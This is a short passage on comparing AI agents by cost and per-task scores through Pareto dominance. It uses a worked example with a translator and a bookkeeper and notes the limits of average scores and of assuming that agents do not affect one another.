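Raising *q* never lowers this amount. So at equal cost, an agent that is at least as good on every task anyone cares about is no worse for anyone, whatever their needs and alternatives. Suppose agent C also costs $20 and scores 0.90, 0.90 and 0.70 on the three tasks. It is worth $50 to the translator and $60 to the bookkeeper, the same as each woman's favourite, so neither gains by switching. But a shop that knew nothing about its customers could safely recommend C.

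The exception can't rank agents across all computable environments, because every policy is Pareto optimal there. It can apply to the much smaller set of tasks people care about, but a higher overall score doesn't show that it does, since agent B has a higher average than A but is worse at translation.

"Every task anyone cares about" also has to include how much checking the work needs and whether the agent respects its owner's limits. The formula assumes that one person's agent doesn't affect anyone else's results. If a bookkeeper used agent C to take a competitor's clients, C could be the better agent on every task and still leave the competitor worse off.
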